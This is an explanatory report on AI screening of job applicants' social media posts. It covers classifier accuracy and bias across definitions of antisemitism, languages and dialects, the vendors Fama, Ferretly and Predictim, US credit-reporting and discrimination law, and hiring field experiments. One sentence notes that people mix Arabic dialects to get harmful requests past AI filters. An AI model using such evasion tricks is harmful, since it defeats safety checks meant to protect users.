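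Newer models are better at telling posts that report hateful remarks from posts that make them. Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, tested open models on 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram. Most of the older models did better when the researchers included the account name. For example, if a post containing an antisemitic remark comes from the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a Jewish weekly, it is probably reporting the remark. The newest models gained little or nothing from the name, apparently because they could recognise reporting from the text alone.

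The best of them, Gemma 4, reached an F1 of 0.83 and agreed with the expert's labels on 88% of the posts. A second, non-expert human coder agreed with the expert on about 86% of a random half of the posts, so by that measure the model was about as good as a second person. The difference between Gemma 4's F1 and Patel and colleagues' 0.66 is not a clean measure of progress, because the language, posts and labelling rules all differed.

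Missing context remains a problem even for capable models. Some of the tweets labelled harmless that HateDay's models rated as most hateful were replies that might have been hateful, but couldn't be judged without the rest of the conversation. *The Gray Area* (2026) gave six models Reddit comments, each with its community's rules and description but not the surrounding discussion. Even on undisputed moderator decisions, Llama 70B had an F1 score of only 0.61, averaged over approvals and removals.

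### One slogan under two definitions

Suppose Ana Souza posted a photo of a banner reading "Stop the genocide in Gaza" at a march in São Paulo in November 2023, with a caption saying she was proud to be there. Any good model would classify the post as supporting the slogan, not just reporting it. Whether the post counts as antisemitic depends on the rule the model has to apply.

Wiedemann and Wehrend based their codebook, a set of detailed labelling rules, on the IHRA definition. The codebook's 26 categories of antisemitism include accusing the Israeli army of genocide against Palestinians, so a model that follows it should flag Ana's post. The researchers note that more and more observers now consider the accusation correct, but argue that it was probably not yet true in the period they studied, which ended in January 2024. The label therefore depends on a judgement about the war as well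 as on the words, and even by their reasoning the same caption written two years later might deserve a different label.

The Jerusalem Declaration, which scholars wrote as an alternative to the IHRA definition, defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against "Jews as Jews". Under the declaration, some critical statements are not antisemitic in themselves. Ana's banner accuses a state of a crime and does not mention Jews, so a model that follows the declaration should not flag the post unless something else in it shows hostility to Jews.

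In a test, this difference in definitions would look like inaccuracy even if a model applied its own definition perfectly. If 50 of 1,000 posts express hatred of Jews and another 100 only repeat the slogan, a model that applies the declaration perfectly flags the 50. Graded against the codebook, which counts all 150, it has a precision of 100%, a recall of 33% and an F1 of 0.5. A model that applies the codebook perfectly flags all 150. Graded against the declaration, it also has an F1 of 0.5, because two-thirds of its flags count as wrong.

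Researchers who use the IHRA definition can still disagree about which posts are antisemitic. All eight models tested by Patel and colleagues flagged the tweet "Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing". The annotators, working from the IHRA definition, had labelled it not antisemitic, and the researchers agreed because it invoked no antisemitic trope. Another research team began with the same definition and treated an accusation of genocide in the opposite way.

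Wiedemann and Wehrend avoided the Jerusalem Declaration partly because many of its distinctions depend on context and intent, which a post's text often does not reveal. That is reasonable for measuring trends across 125,000 posts. However, an officer deciding about one person often needs to know intent most of all, and a rule that ignores intent will be easier to automate but worse at separating critics from bigots.

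*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reports of antisemitic incidents. It avoided the dispute by using only categories that both definitions count as antisemitic. One of these, "condoning terrorism", covers encouraging, justifying or excusing the killing or harming of Jews. The US ground for exclusion uses the words "endorses or espouses". A person can excuse an act without endorsing it, so a tool built around this label would flag people whom the statute may not cover.

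### What written rules change

Agencies could give the model clearer rules, which often helps. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Definitions also helped GPT-4o label the reports in Halevy and colleagues' study, especially those about speech.

Models can apply the same definition of hate speech differently depending on the group targeted. Wang and Song filled 421 HateCheck sentence templates with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. One model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and a second missed them 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models classified a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but usually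 classified the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. With the definition, which does not mention immigrants, one model missed more hateful sentences about them. Even without the definition, one model had classed "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as political commentary. HateCheck labels the sentence hateful, but many people would agree with the model's label.

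Definitions of hate speech also differ in whether they protect political groups. HateDay's annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, and political hatred made up 66% of the hateful German tweets they found. None of the seven groups HateCheck covers is political. A screener looking for hostility to a government or party would get very different results depending on which definition the software used.

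### Arabic, Portuguese and dialects

HateDay gives the broadest comparison across languages. On real tweets, the best available model for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish, both above 30%, raised the European average, while English and Arabic were both at about 10%. In Portuguese, Ana's language, Perspective API scored 94.6% on HateCheck's test sentences but 14.5% on real tweets. Portuguese tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 19 times as common as hateful ones, which gave the software many chances to misclassify offensive language as hate.

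A classifier can be much less accurate on some Arabic dialects than on others, so a single score for Arabic can be misleading. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues asked native speakers to write 24,051 harmful and harmless texts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and in five national dialects. The best classifier was a model that other researchers had pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets, which the team trained further on part of its own dataset. Its F1 score, averaged over safe and unsafe texts, was 0.96 on Modern Standard and Egyptian Arabic but 0.85 on Moroccan.

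When the task was to identify the type of harm, such as fraud, bullying or hate speech, the classifier's score fell to 0.92 for Egyptian and 0.69 for Moroccan. Small general-purpose language models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 across all varieties on the simpler task of labelling texts safe or unsafe. The test used the kind of requests people type to a chatbot, so it is better evidence of the effect of dialect than of accuracy on posts.

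The largest recent models seem less sensitive to dialect. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested how well models detect sexism in Arabic comments, comparing the most dialectal quarter of comments in each dialect with the least dialectal quarter. Error rates on the most dialectal comments were 19.1 percentage points higher for Fanar and 12.5 points higher for ALLaM, both Arabic language models. For GPT-5.6 Terra the difference was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most models still did worst on Egyptian comments, and dialect did not explain most of that gap. The Egyptian annotators may have judged sexism by different standards, which could account for part of it.

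Mixed-language posts are harder to assess from these results because each text in Zaghouani and colleagues' collection has a single dialect label. A Moroccan student might write half a sentence in Moroccan Arabic and finish it in French. Zaghouani and colleagues also cite work showing that people deliberately combine dialects to get harmful requests past filters.

### Ordinary words that software flags

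Two 2019 studies, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), showed that hate speech classifiers penalised African American English, the variety that many Black Americans speak. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this variety offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found the same bias in all five. The people who labelled the training posts were part of the cause. A 2022 study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

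Classifiers of that generation are still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular free classifier, and found that it rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English. How many more people it flags as a result depends on the cut-off score, and Ghimire argues that a seemingly neutral cut-off turns the biased ratings into unequal treatment.

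Larger language models no longer seem to flag text merely for mentioning Muslims or gay people. When Wang and Song compared harmless sentences that differed only in the group named, their four models wrongly flagged sentences about each group at nearly equal rates. The remaining differences came from slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for themselves.

AI models still judge slurs badly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared nine systems' judgments of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, with the majority view of at least five raters from the community the slur targets. Overall agreement ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and nearly every system did no better than chance on the slur for Black people. WildGuard, a program built to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful.

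Better instructions only partly helped. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language did not break the rules, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had just become less likely to flag any of the posts, including the derogatory ones.

Most of the systems dated from 2024. The community raters were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a screener often cannot know from a post. A profile photo or the applicant's other posts might improve the judgement, but using them would make race or sexuality part of the check.

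### From one post to a whole person

All these tests measure accuracy on one post at a time, but a screener judges someone who may have written thousands, so small error rates add up. On Majumdar and colleagues' random posts, Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless ones. If Ana has written 2,000 harmless posts in five years, that rate would give her about 30 false flags. Even a model that wrongly flagged only one harmless post in 1,000 would have an 86% chance of flagging her at least once, assuming its mistakes were independent.

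A classifier's errors are not independent, so false flags are spread less evenly across people than the average error rate suggests. A historian who quotes propaganda, or a man who calls his friends by a reclaimed slur, would be falsely flagged repeatedly for the same reason, while most people would get few or no false flags. An officer might take the repeated flags as confirmation, although they would all come from the same mistake.

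Reading everything a person has written could also help. Earlier posts mocking a politician make it easier to see that a later one is a joke, and current models can process a long series of posts at once. To test whether this works, researchers would need posts spanning several years from people whose views they already knew. They would also need to keep the standard for classifying posts fixed, because a phrase's meaning or political weight can change between when someone posts it and when an officer reads it.

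Even then, a report that counts flags would partly measure how much someone writes. At Gemini 3.5's error rates, a harmless applicant with 5,000 posts would get about 75 flags, while a hostile one with 100 posts, ten of them hateful, would get about eight.

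## Companies that screen job applicants' posts, and the US law they work under

Employers can buy reports in which software judges everything a person has posted. Two of the main sellers are Ferretly and Fama, a Los Angeles company founded in 2015 that claims more than 3,600 corporate clients. Ferretly charges from $29 a report and puts Fama's price at $35 or more plus a set-up fee. Nobody will read thousands of posts at those prices, so the software has to do most of the reading, and people review what it flags.

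### Why employers pay for the reports

Fama's *Best Social Media Background Check* argues that applicants now use generative AI to polish their CVs and rehearse interviews, while years of public behaviour are harder to fake. Posts may also contain threats or harassment that a criminal record check would miss. Some employers worry about their reputation, and Fama's *Social Media Screening for Employment Because Behavior Matters* warns them about staff who "celebrate violence" online. An advertising executive quoted in VICE's *This Is How Employers Screen Your Old Social Media Posts* checked for anything illegal, tone and opinions, and signs that applicants had been working for rivals.

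To support its argument, Fama says it found school administrators writing that they wanted to "punch little girls in the throat", which a school would want to know. It also says it prevented a workplace shooting by finding a hit list and a manifesto, but it gives no date, place or client, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Fama is only partly right about fakery. BetaNews' *The surprising state of social media background checks in 2020* cites a survey in which 43% of people had used privacy settings to keep employers from seeing their posts, and the same share had a separate account under an alias. Screening is therefore most likely to catch people who did not think to hide anything. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether online profiles predict job performance.

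Employers also have a legal reason to hire an outside company instead of reading applicants' posts themselves. A recruiter who opens a woman's Instagram account may learn that she is pregnant or disabled. "You've seen something you're not supposed to see," Ben Mones, Fama's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Business Journal. If the recruiter then rejects her, the employer may struggle to prove that the discovery played no part. An outside company can read the account and pass on only what matters for the job.

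### From the order to the report

If the American firm that wants to hire Ana Souza orders a check on her, it must first get her written permission. Fama then looks for her accounts using three identifiers, such as her name, email address and location. Ferretly can start from an uploaded CV, identity document or photograph. Ferretly scores how well each profile it finds matches her, keeps the strong matches and asks the customer to confirm the rest. Unless the firm uses Ferretly's analysts, a recruiter who has perhaps never met Ana may have to decide from a small profile picture whether an account belongs to her or to another Ana Souza.

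Fama collects public material from more than 10,000 sources, including X, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and goes back seven years. Ana is 27, so the search reaches back to when she was a 20-year-old student. Ferretly has claimed over a million sources, but the numbers are hard to compare because neither company defines a source. Both say they read only public content.

The software then sorts the posts. Fama's standard product looks for eight types of misconduct, including harassment, hate speech and threats. Fama also offers to screen posts against the employer's own policies, in which case the report lists the clause that each flagged post breaks. An applicant can then argue about whether the post broke that rule, which is not possible with a label such as "Bad". This helps only if the policy is specific, since a clause against "conduct that harms our reputation" could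 cover almost any opinion.

Ferretly advertises 14 screening categories, including politics. Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Background Screening* lists 13, including self-harm. The company also offers an OCEAN personality assessment, which uses people's public activity to rate their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ana could explain a flagged post, but it's hard to see how she could answer a low conscientiousness rating based on all her posts.

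Fama says trained analysts review every flagged post and can tell a film quotation from a threat. At Ferretly, analyst review is optional. Analysts can remove false positives, but they cannot find posts the software missed if they see only the flagged ones.

Fama also removes information about protected traits such as race, religion, gender and disability. This can remove the context that shows a post is harmless, such as the fact that a writer using a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it targets. An analyst who works this out from Ana's photographs cannot tell the recruiter, so the only fair option is to drop the flag.

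The report usually arrives within a day. The employer can pay for checks to continue after hiring. Ferretly scans new public posts on a schedule the customer sets and sends an email when it flags one. Customers can add their own keywords, so a firm could in principle search for its own name or a trade union's. Ana's firm would probably order its first report before her visa interview, when her Instagram account was still private. Once she made the account public for the consulate, a later check could cover all of it.

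### What "95% accurate" could mean

Fama says audits of its AI models show "near-perfect accuracy levels of over 95%" before human review. It also claims a "95%+ match accuracy rate" for finding the right profiles. It doesn't describe the test posts or say who labelled them or how it calculated either figure. Ferretly promises "fewer missed profiles" and "fewer false positives" on its product pages but gives no rate for either.

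The first Fama figure could mean at least two very different things, and a customer needs to know which. Suppose Ana has written 2,000 posts, ten of which break the employer's policy. If the figure means that the software judges 95% of each kind of post correctly, it flags nine or ten of the bad posts and about 100 of the 1,990 harmless ones, so more than nine flags in ten are wrong. Making the report accurate would then depend mostly on the analysts. If the figure means that 95% of flagged posts deserve their flag, only one flag in 20 is wrong.

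The 95% matching figure is also ambiguous, because it could apply to each account or to the whole report. BetaNews put the average number of accounts per person at about seven. If each of seven matched accounts has a 95% chance of being the right one, and the errors are independent, the report has a 30% chance of including a stranger's posts. If the 95% applies to whole reports, the chance is 5%.

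Fama also says that candidates flagged for one piece of concerning content average 18 "problematic incidents", which it takes as a sign of a pattern of behaviour. That may be true of many of them, but a few very active users, or repeated misreadings of the same kind of post, could also produce that average. To tell these explanations apart, Fama would have to publish how often a second reader agreed with its flags.

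### The 340-page report

In 2020 an applicant for a job with a religious organisation posted parts of a Fama report on Twitter. The report ran to more than 340 pages, according to BetaNews. The software flagged every tweet the applicant had liked that contained a four-letter word or mentioned alcohol. It marked "trans", "cis" and "homosexuals" as bad language, and counted some plainly ironic tweets in the applicant's favour. The BetaNews author works for a background-check firm, which may compete with Fama, but the examples came from the applicant's screenshots. The video that Seitz described in the Daily Dot showed a similar 300-page report, which could be the same one.

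Neither article printed a reply from Fama, though Seitz had asked for one. The nearest thing to a reply is a general statement from Mones, quoted by the student blogger jesswhosback in *Reflection of the week*, that employers care little about habits such as drinking and are focused on keeping out bullies and misogynists. If so, most of those 340 pages were useless to the customer. The software may have flagged everything and left the customer to choose what mattered, or a religious employer may have wanted to know about swearing.

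The episode is weak evidence about Fama's current software, because models now handle context much better and Fama says that analysts check every flag. But it shows how a bad report causes problems for both sides, since a recruiter given 340 pages will probably read only the first few, and the applicant cannot tell which flag, if any, decided the outcome.

### Predictim's ratings of babysitters

In 2018 Predictim, a start-up from a University of California incubator, charged parents from $24.99 to scan a babysitter's Facebook, Twitter and Instagram posts and rate her from 1 to 5 for risks such as drug abuse, bullying and a "bad attitude". Harwell's *Wanted* describes the scan of Malissa Nielsen, a 24-year-old sitter who was rated "very low risk" for drugs but got a 2 for bullying and disrespect. The mother who ordered the scan had trusted Nielsen but began to have doubts, asking, "So why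 did she come in at a 2 and not a 1?"

The system could not give her an explanation. Parents saw the posts or phrases behind a rating only in the highest-risk cases. According to Sophos, chief executive Sal Parsa denied that the software was "blackbox magic" and told the BBC that there was proof whenever it flagged someone as abusive. Even if that was true of the worst ratings, it would not explain Nielsen's 2. Parsa also said that a rating "may or may not reflect the sitter's actual attributes", which is hard to reconcile with selling it as a way to screen sitters.

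Nielsen had given permission, but she thought the parents would only look at her accounts. She could not easily refuse, because Predictim emailed sitters that the parent "will not be able to hire you until you complete this request". Parents did not have to show her the result.

Facebook restricted Predictim's access because Facebook's rules barred developers from using personal data to make hiring decisions, and Twitter cut off Predictim's bulk access to tweets, NDTV reported. Parsa replied that the company would get the public posts "from other means". By December 2018, Predictim was delaying its launch because of the criticism, according to Best Practice AI, a directory of business uses of AI. Fama lists X, Facebook and Instagram among the platforms it searches, but its guide does not explain how it obtains the posts.

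### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, mainly to regulate credit bureaus. It covers "consumer reports", which outside companies compile on people for purposes such as lending and hiring. According to the law firm alert on JD Supra, social media checks fall under the Act because posts reveal an applicant's "personal characteristics" and "mode of living", which are part of its definition of a consumer report.

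The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, took the same view in 2011 after investigating Social Intelligence, an early screening company that Fama later bought. In a letter to the company's lawyer, the FTC's Mithal (2011) wrote that Social Intelligence was a consumer reporting agency and that its duties "apply equally in the social networking context". The FTC closed the case without action after reviewing the company's procedures. Mithal warned that this did not rule out a violation, though some people took it as approval. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle what the FTC called its first case under the Act about the use of online information, including social media data, in hiring.

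The table follows the order through the Act's main duties, as the FTC explains them to employers.

| Stage | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordering | Employer | Tell the applicant in a separate written notice; get written permission; certify to the screening company that it will follow the Act and not discriminate |
| Compiling the report | Screening company | Take reasonable steps to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" |
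| Before a rejection based on the report | Employer | Give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of her rights |
| After the rejection | Employer | Name the screening company; tell the applicant that she can dispute errors and get another free copy within 60 days |

If Predictim's ratings counted as consumer reports, these rules would have given Nielsen much of what she lacked. A parent would have had to show her the rating of 2 before turning her down because of it.

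These rules still give Ana less protection than the table suggests. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, the notice only has to state that the employer may obtain a consumer report. It need not mention social media, so she may think she is agreeing to a criminal record check. One signature can cover her whole employment if the form makes this clear, so the employer can keep monitoring her posts. She can refuse to sign, but the Act doesn't require the firm to keep considering her.

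Before an employer acts against an applicant because of a screening report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to give her a copy, but the Act sets no minimum time for her to respond. The employer does not have to say which post it objected to. She can dispute the report if it is inaccurate or incomplete, which should cover posts by someone with the same name and a photograph of a slogan shown without its caption. It is less clear whether a dispute would succeed if the report quotes her correctly but calls a joke a threat. She could argue that the label is inaccurate, and the screening company could answer that it is only an opinion.

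The Act bars reports of most adverse information more than seven years old, except for jobs paying $75,000 or more. Fama describes its seven-year search as the period the Act allows. But an engineer like Ana might well earn $75,000, in which case the seven-year limit is Fama's choice and another company could go back further.

Ferretly's self-harm category could capture medical information, which a screening company may put in a hiring report only if it is relevant to the job and the applicant has specifically agreed in writing. The Act's definition of medical information includes what a person says about her own mental health. A post in which Ana described hurting herself would arguably count, and if it did, a general permission form would not be enough.

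### Whether the Act covers AI hiring tools

The Act clearly covers reports like Fama's. It may not cover software that scores applicants inside an employer's own hiring system, and a current lawsuit tests this. Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued Eightfold AI in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, thought the case could be the first to argue that an AI hiring tool violates the Act.

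The case is now in federal court. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint alleges that Eightfold compiled applicants' data without telling them or getting their consent, and labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before any human saw their applications. Bloomberg Government reports that the applicants also allege the company scraped data on more than a billion workers.

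In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (MLex, 2026) summarises its argument that it supplies software with which employers analyse, for their own use, information that applicants gave them. That would make it no more a credit bureau than the maker of a spreadsheet in which a recruiter ranks applicants. The argument is strong if Eightfold only read the CVs that people submitted, but much weaker if the allegation about scraping is true, because applicants did not provide the scraped data. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

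According to the law firm ZwillGen, if the applicants win, vendors of such tools could have to meet the Act's accuracy standard and set up a way to handle disputes, and employers might have to show rejected applicants their scores. If Eightfold wins, Fama's and Ferretly's basic reports would still fall under the Act, because those companies collect the posts themselves and sell the results. But the ruling might encourage vendors to design products as tools that the employer operates. Ferretly already lets customers upload an applicant's CV, confirm the applicant's accounts and read the results on their own dashboard.

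### Employers who search for themselves

The Act does not apply to employers that do their own searches. If a recruiter searches for Ana's name online, finds the gun enthusiast with the same name and rejects Ana, the firm doesn't have to notify her, give her a copy of what it found or let her respond, so she may never know it happened. Most hiring managers in the 2018 poll looked candidates up on social networks, so such searches are probably far more common than bought reports.

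Congress drew the line there because it was worried about companies that keep files on strangers and sell them. A law against recruiters reading public web pages would also be nearly impossible to enforce. But the result is perverse, because an employer who pays for trained analysts takes on legal duties that an employer who glances at a profile avoids. Fama has a point that manual searching is risky, though it gains from employers' fear of doing it themselves.

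Language models make the gap bigger, because a recruiter can now ask a general-purpose chatbot to search for Ana's posts and summarise anything worrying. The law is unsettled on whether the chatbot's maker then counts as a company that compiles reports on people. The maker's first defence would presumably be Eightfold's argument about software for internal use.

An applicant who finds out may have other claims. MTAS's *Social Media*, guidance from a University of Tennessee service that advises city governments, lists discrimination, privacy and defamation among the possible claims when a city relies on online information that is inaccurate or about the wrong person.

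### Discrimination law

Federal discrimination law does cover an employer's own searches. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, and the FTC tell employers in a joint guide that it applies to background information "regardless of how you got the information". An employer may not reject someone because of race, colour, national origin, sex, religion, disability, genetic information or, for people aged 40 or older, age, and must apply the same standards to everyone. A firm that checks accounts only for applicants with foreign names breaks the law even if it finds nothing.

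Ferretly maps where a person seems to have been and marks links to "foreign adversaries" and countries under sanctions or export restrictions. A defence contractor may have good legal reasons to ask about such links, but a supermarket that rejected applicants for having family in one of those countries would probably be discriminating by national origin.

A neutral rule can also be illegal if it rejects many more people from one protected group and does not help to identify good employees. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Screening applicants with the older classifiers that rate African American English as more toxic than standard English could well be illegal on this ground. A Black applicant would have difficulty proving it, because she sees only her own report, while the employer and the vendor hold the figures for everyone else.

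Federal support for such cases has also weakened. A June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing the disparate-impact rule contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The memo does not repeal the rule, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue.

The best-known suit is *Mobley v. Workday*, over software that many employers use to sort applications. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its software rejected applicants at other companies in violation of California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The case concerns applications, not posts, but a vendor that screens posts for many employers could face the same kind of claim.

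### Political opinions and state law

Political opinion is not on the federal list of protected traits, and the First Amendment restricts only the government, including a city hiring an engineer. In most places, a private firm can therefore reject an applicant for sharing an article that called an American war a crime. The main federal exception is labour law, which bars most private employers from refusing to hire someone for supporting a union.

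Some states go further, but their laws vary. California broadly protects the political activity of both applicants and employees. New York bars employers from rejecting applicants for lawful political activity outside work, but defines this as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising money for a candidate, party or advocacy group. Ana's posts from a march would not qualify. Colorado bars employers from firing people for nearly any lawful activity outside work, but its law doesn't protect applicants.

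State laws on passwords are more common. In 2018, 26 states limited employers' power to demand access to applicants' personal accounts, according to a count NDTV reported, and New York added its own law in 2024. Brad Shear, a lawyer specialising in social media, thought Predictim's requests broke such laws, while Parsa called the service "perfectly legal". These laws generally don't stop employers from reading public posts, so they protect Ana's account only while it is locked.

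The newest state and local laws deal with automated hiring. They were not written for posts and fit them unevenly:

- New York City has since 2023 required a yearly bias audit of tools whose scores or recommendations largely drive hiring decisions. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, and does not test whether the tool understood anyone's posts. A report that only lists flagged posts may fall outside the law.
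- California's civil rights rules on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to such systems and make employers keep the data for four years, which would help an applicant who needs proof. By July 2026 regulators were looking harder at hiring software, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).
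- Illinois has since January 2026 barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and requires them to tell people when they use it in hiring.

Other recent measures concern people who already have jobs. A California bill to stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers still needed the governor's signature when Mills wrote on 1 October 2026. A Connecticut law that took effect that day requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs.

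## Experiments on how employers and hiring software use online profiles

Recruiters who privately look up an applicant and reject her because of what they find usually leave no evidence. Researchers therefore run field experiments in which they send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in one trait and compare the replies. In two of these experiments, the trait appeared only on the applicant's Facebook profile. The application did not mention the profile, so employers could react to the trait only if they searched for the applicant's name.

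### Religion and sexual orientation in the United States

In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) sent 4,173 usable applications for technical, managerial and analytic jobs to US employers in 2013, one to each. The applicant was always a man with a master's degree in information systems and the same qualifications, work history and photograph. He had one of four Facebook profiles, each with a different surname. "Adam" was either Muslim or Christian, and "Mike" was either gay or straight.

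The researchers built the profiles from interests and quotations on 15,065 public profiles at the college the fictional applicant had supposedly attended. They invented surnames that made his full name unique, so that a search would lead to the right profile. They also tested possible names on 496 people and chose ones that did not hint at religion or sexual orientation.

Mike got an interview invitation, or callback, from 10.7% of employers when presented as gay and 10.6% when presented as straight. Adam's results depended on where the employer was.

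| Employers | Christian Adam | Muslim Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6% (134 of 1,060) | 11.0% (112 of 1,022) |
| Ten most Republican states | 17.3% (9 of 52) | 2.3% (1 of 44) |
| Republican counties | 22.6% (14 of 62) | 6.3% (4 of 64) |
| Democratic counties | 12.1% (74 of 610) | 12.4% (71 of 574) |

The national gap could easily be due to chance, but the gap in Republican areas was much larger and remained when Acquisti and Fong left out any single state or controlled for differences between employers and jobs. They also had reason to look there because surveys had found more negative attitudes to Muslims among Republicans.

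However, the result for Republican states rests on ten callbacks and the result for Republican counties on 18. The two results also suggest different kinds of bias when compared with the callback rate for Mike, whose profiles did not mention religion. In Republican states, Mike's rate was 14.8%, and Christian Adam did about as well but Muslim Adam did far worse. In Republican counties, Mike's rate was 9.0%, and Muslim Adam did about as well but Christian Adam did far better. Some employers may penalise Muslims and others favour Christians, but with so few callbacks it is hard to tell how large either effect is.

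### How many employers looked

Because the applicant's names were unique, almost anyone who searched for them was probably an employer. Acquisti and Fong used Google's published statistics on U.S. searches for each name and paid LinkedIn accounts, which recorded visits to the applicant's profiles. They estimated that at least 10.3% of employers had searched for him and that the true share was probably about 28.8%.

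Both sources miss some searches. Google gave no exact count below ten searches a month, LinkedIn did not record visitors who had not logged in, and nobody outside Facebook could see searches made on Facebook itself. Still, the higher estimate is not far from the 37% of hiring managers who said in a 2013 survey that they at least occasionally checked candidates on social media.

If 29% of employers searched for applicants online, the other 71% could not have reacted to the profiles, so a national callback gap of 1.7 percentage points would mean a gap of about six points among those who searched. For Republican states, Acquisti and Fong calculated that if 30% of employers searched, those employers would have had to call back about 52% of Christian applicants and 2% of Muslim ones to produce the gap. It is more likely that employers there searched more often, or that chance exaggerated the gap.

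The same reasoning makes the result for sexual orientation less reassuring. Allowing for chance, the national figures are compatible with a penalty of up to 2.6 points for the gay applicant. If only 29% of employers looked, the penalty among them could be as large as about nine points.

Surveys now give much higher figures. Baker, Grimm and Ofek-Shanny put the share of employers who screen candidates on social media above 90%. But a firm that looks up only its finalists can answer yes to a survey even if it never searches for most of its applicants. The experiment also could not detect the effect of searches that employers made after an interview.

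### Origin in France

In *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?*, Manant, Pajak and Soulié (2017) applied for accounting jobs in the Paris area between March 2012 and March 2013 as two fictitious applicants with French names and the same qualifications. One applicant's Facebook profile said he came from Brive-la-Gaillarde, a French town, and spoke Italian. The other's said he came from Marrakech and spoke Moroccan Arabic.

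| Period | French profile | Moroccan profile |
|---|---|---|
| March to September 2012 | 21.3% (49 of 230) | 13.4% (31 of 232) |
| October and November 2012, with new names | 16.0% (13 of 81) | 7.1% (5 of 70) |
| December 2012 to March 2013, after Facebook changed its layout | 8.3% (9 of 109) | 13.0% (15 of 115) |

In the main experiment, the Moroccan applicant got 37% fewer callbacks than the other applicant. The researchers then changed both names, in case recruiters had preferred one of them, and found a gap of similar size. The first two periods are good evidence that some recruiters looked at the applicants' online profiles and discriminated.

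Manant and colleagues did not try to count how many recruiters had looked at the profiles, because Facebook did not allow tracking code on a profile and an IP address often identifies the employer's internet provider instead of the employer. The gap in callbacks gives a rough minimum. If the profile affected callbacks only by putting recruiters off the Moroccan applicant, at least 37% of the recruiters who would otherwise have called him must have looked at it.

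The true effect may well be smaller than estimated. Allowing for chance, the main experiment is compatible with a gap of about one to 15 percentage points. Earlier French studies that openly revealed applicants' Arab origin in applications for similar jobs found callback gaps of 35% to 40%. A trait visible only on Facebook could have the same effect only if nearly every interested recruiter looked at the profile, or if those who looked reacted more strongly than recruiters in the earlier studies.

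The results from the third period are the hardest to explain. In December 2012 Facebook moved languages from the front page of each profile to a second tab. The gap then closed, and Manant and colleagues took this as a sign that recruiters read only the front page. But the front page still showed Marrakech. The French applicant's callback rate also halved, although the change hid nothing about him likely to put recruiters off. The period had only 24 callbacks, so chance may explain much of this.

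Both experiments are more than 13 years old, and each covers a narrow set of jobs. They tested how recruiters reacted to who an applicant was, and the posts showed no misconduct. An employer could avoid that kind of discrimination and still argue that reading profiles helps to find good staff.

### Whether profiles predict job performance

Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016), in *Social Media for Selection?*, tested that argument on 416 students at a large American university who were about to look for work. The students gave the researchers access to their Facebook profiles, which the researchers saved and showed to 86 recruiters visiting the campus. Each recruiter read about five profiles, without CVs, and rated each student's suitability for employment and ten qualities, such as dependability and intelligence.

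About a year later, the researchers asked the students' supervisors how well the students were doing and received ratings for 142 of them. They calculated correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All figures below are adjusted for imprecision in the supervisors' ratings.

| Predictor | Correlation with overall job performance |
|---|---|
| Recruiter's rating of suitability | −0.08 |
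| Recruiter's average rating on the ten qualities | −0.14 |
| Self-reported score on a college entrance test | 0.23 |
| Student's confidence in their own abilities, by questionnaire | 0.31 |

The recruiters' ratings did not predict who would do well, even when added to tests and questionnaires, and did not predict who would leave the job. Flaws in the supervisors' ratings cannot fully explain this, because the test scores and questionnaires did predict those ratings. With 142 people, the plausible range for the correlation between the suitability rating and job performance is −0.25 to 0.09, so profiles might have helped slightly, but a useful effect is unlikely.

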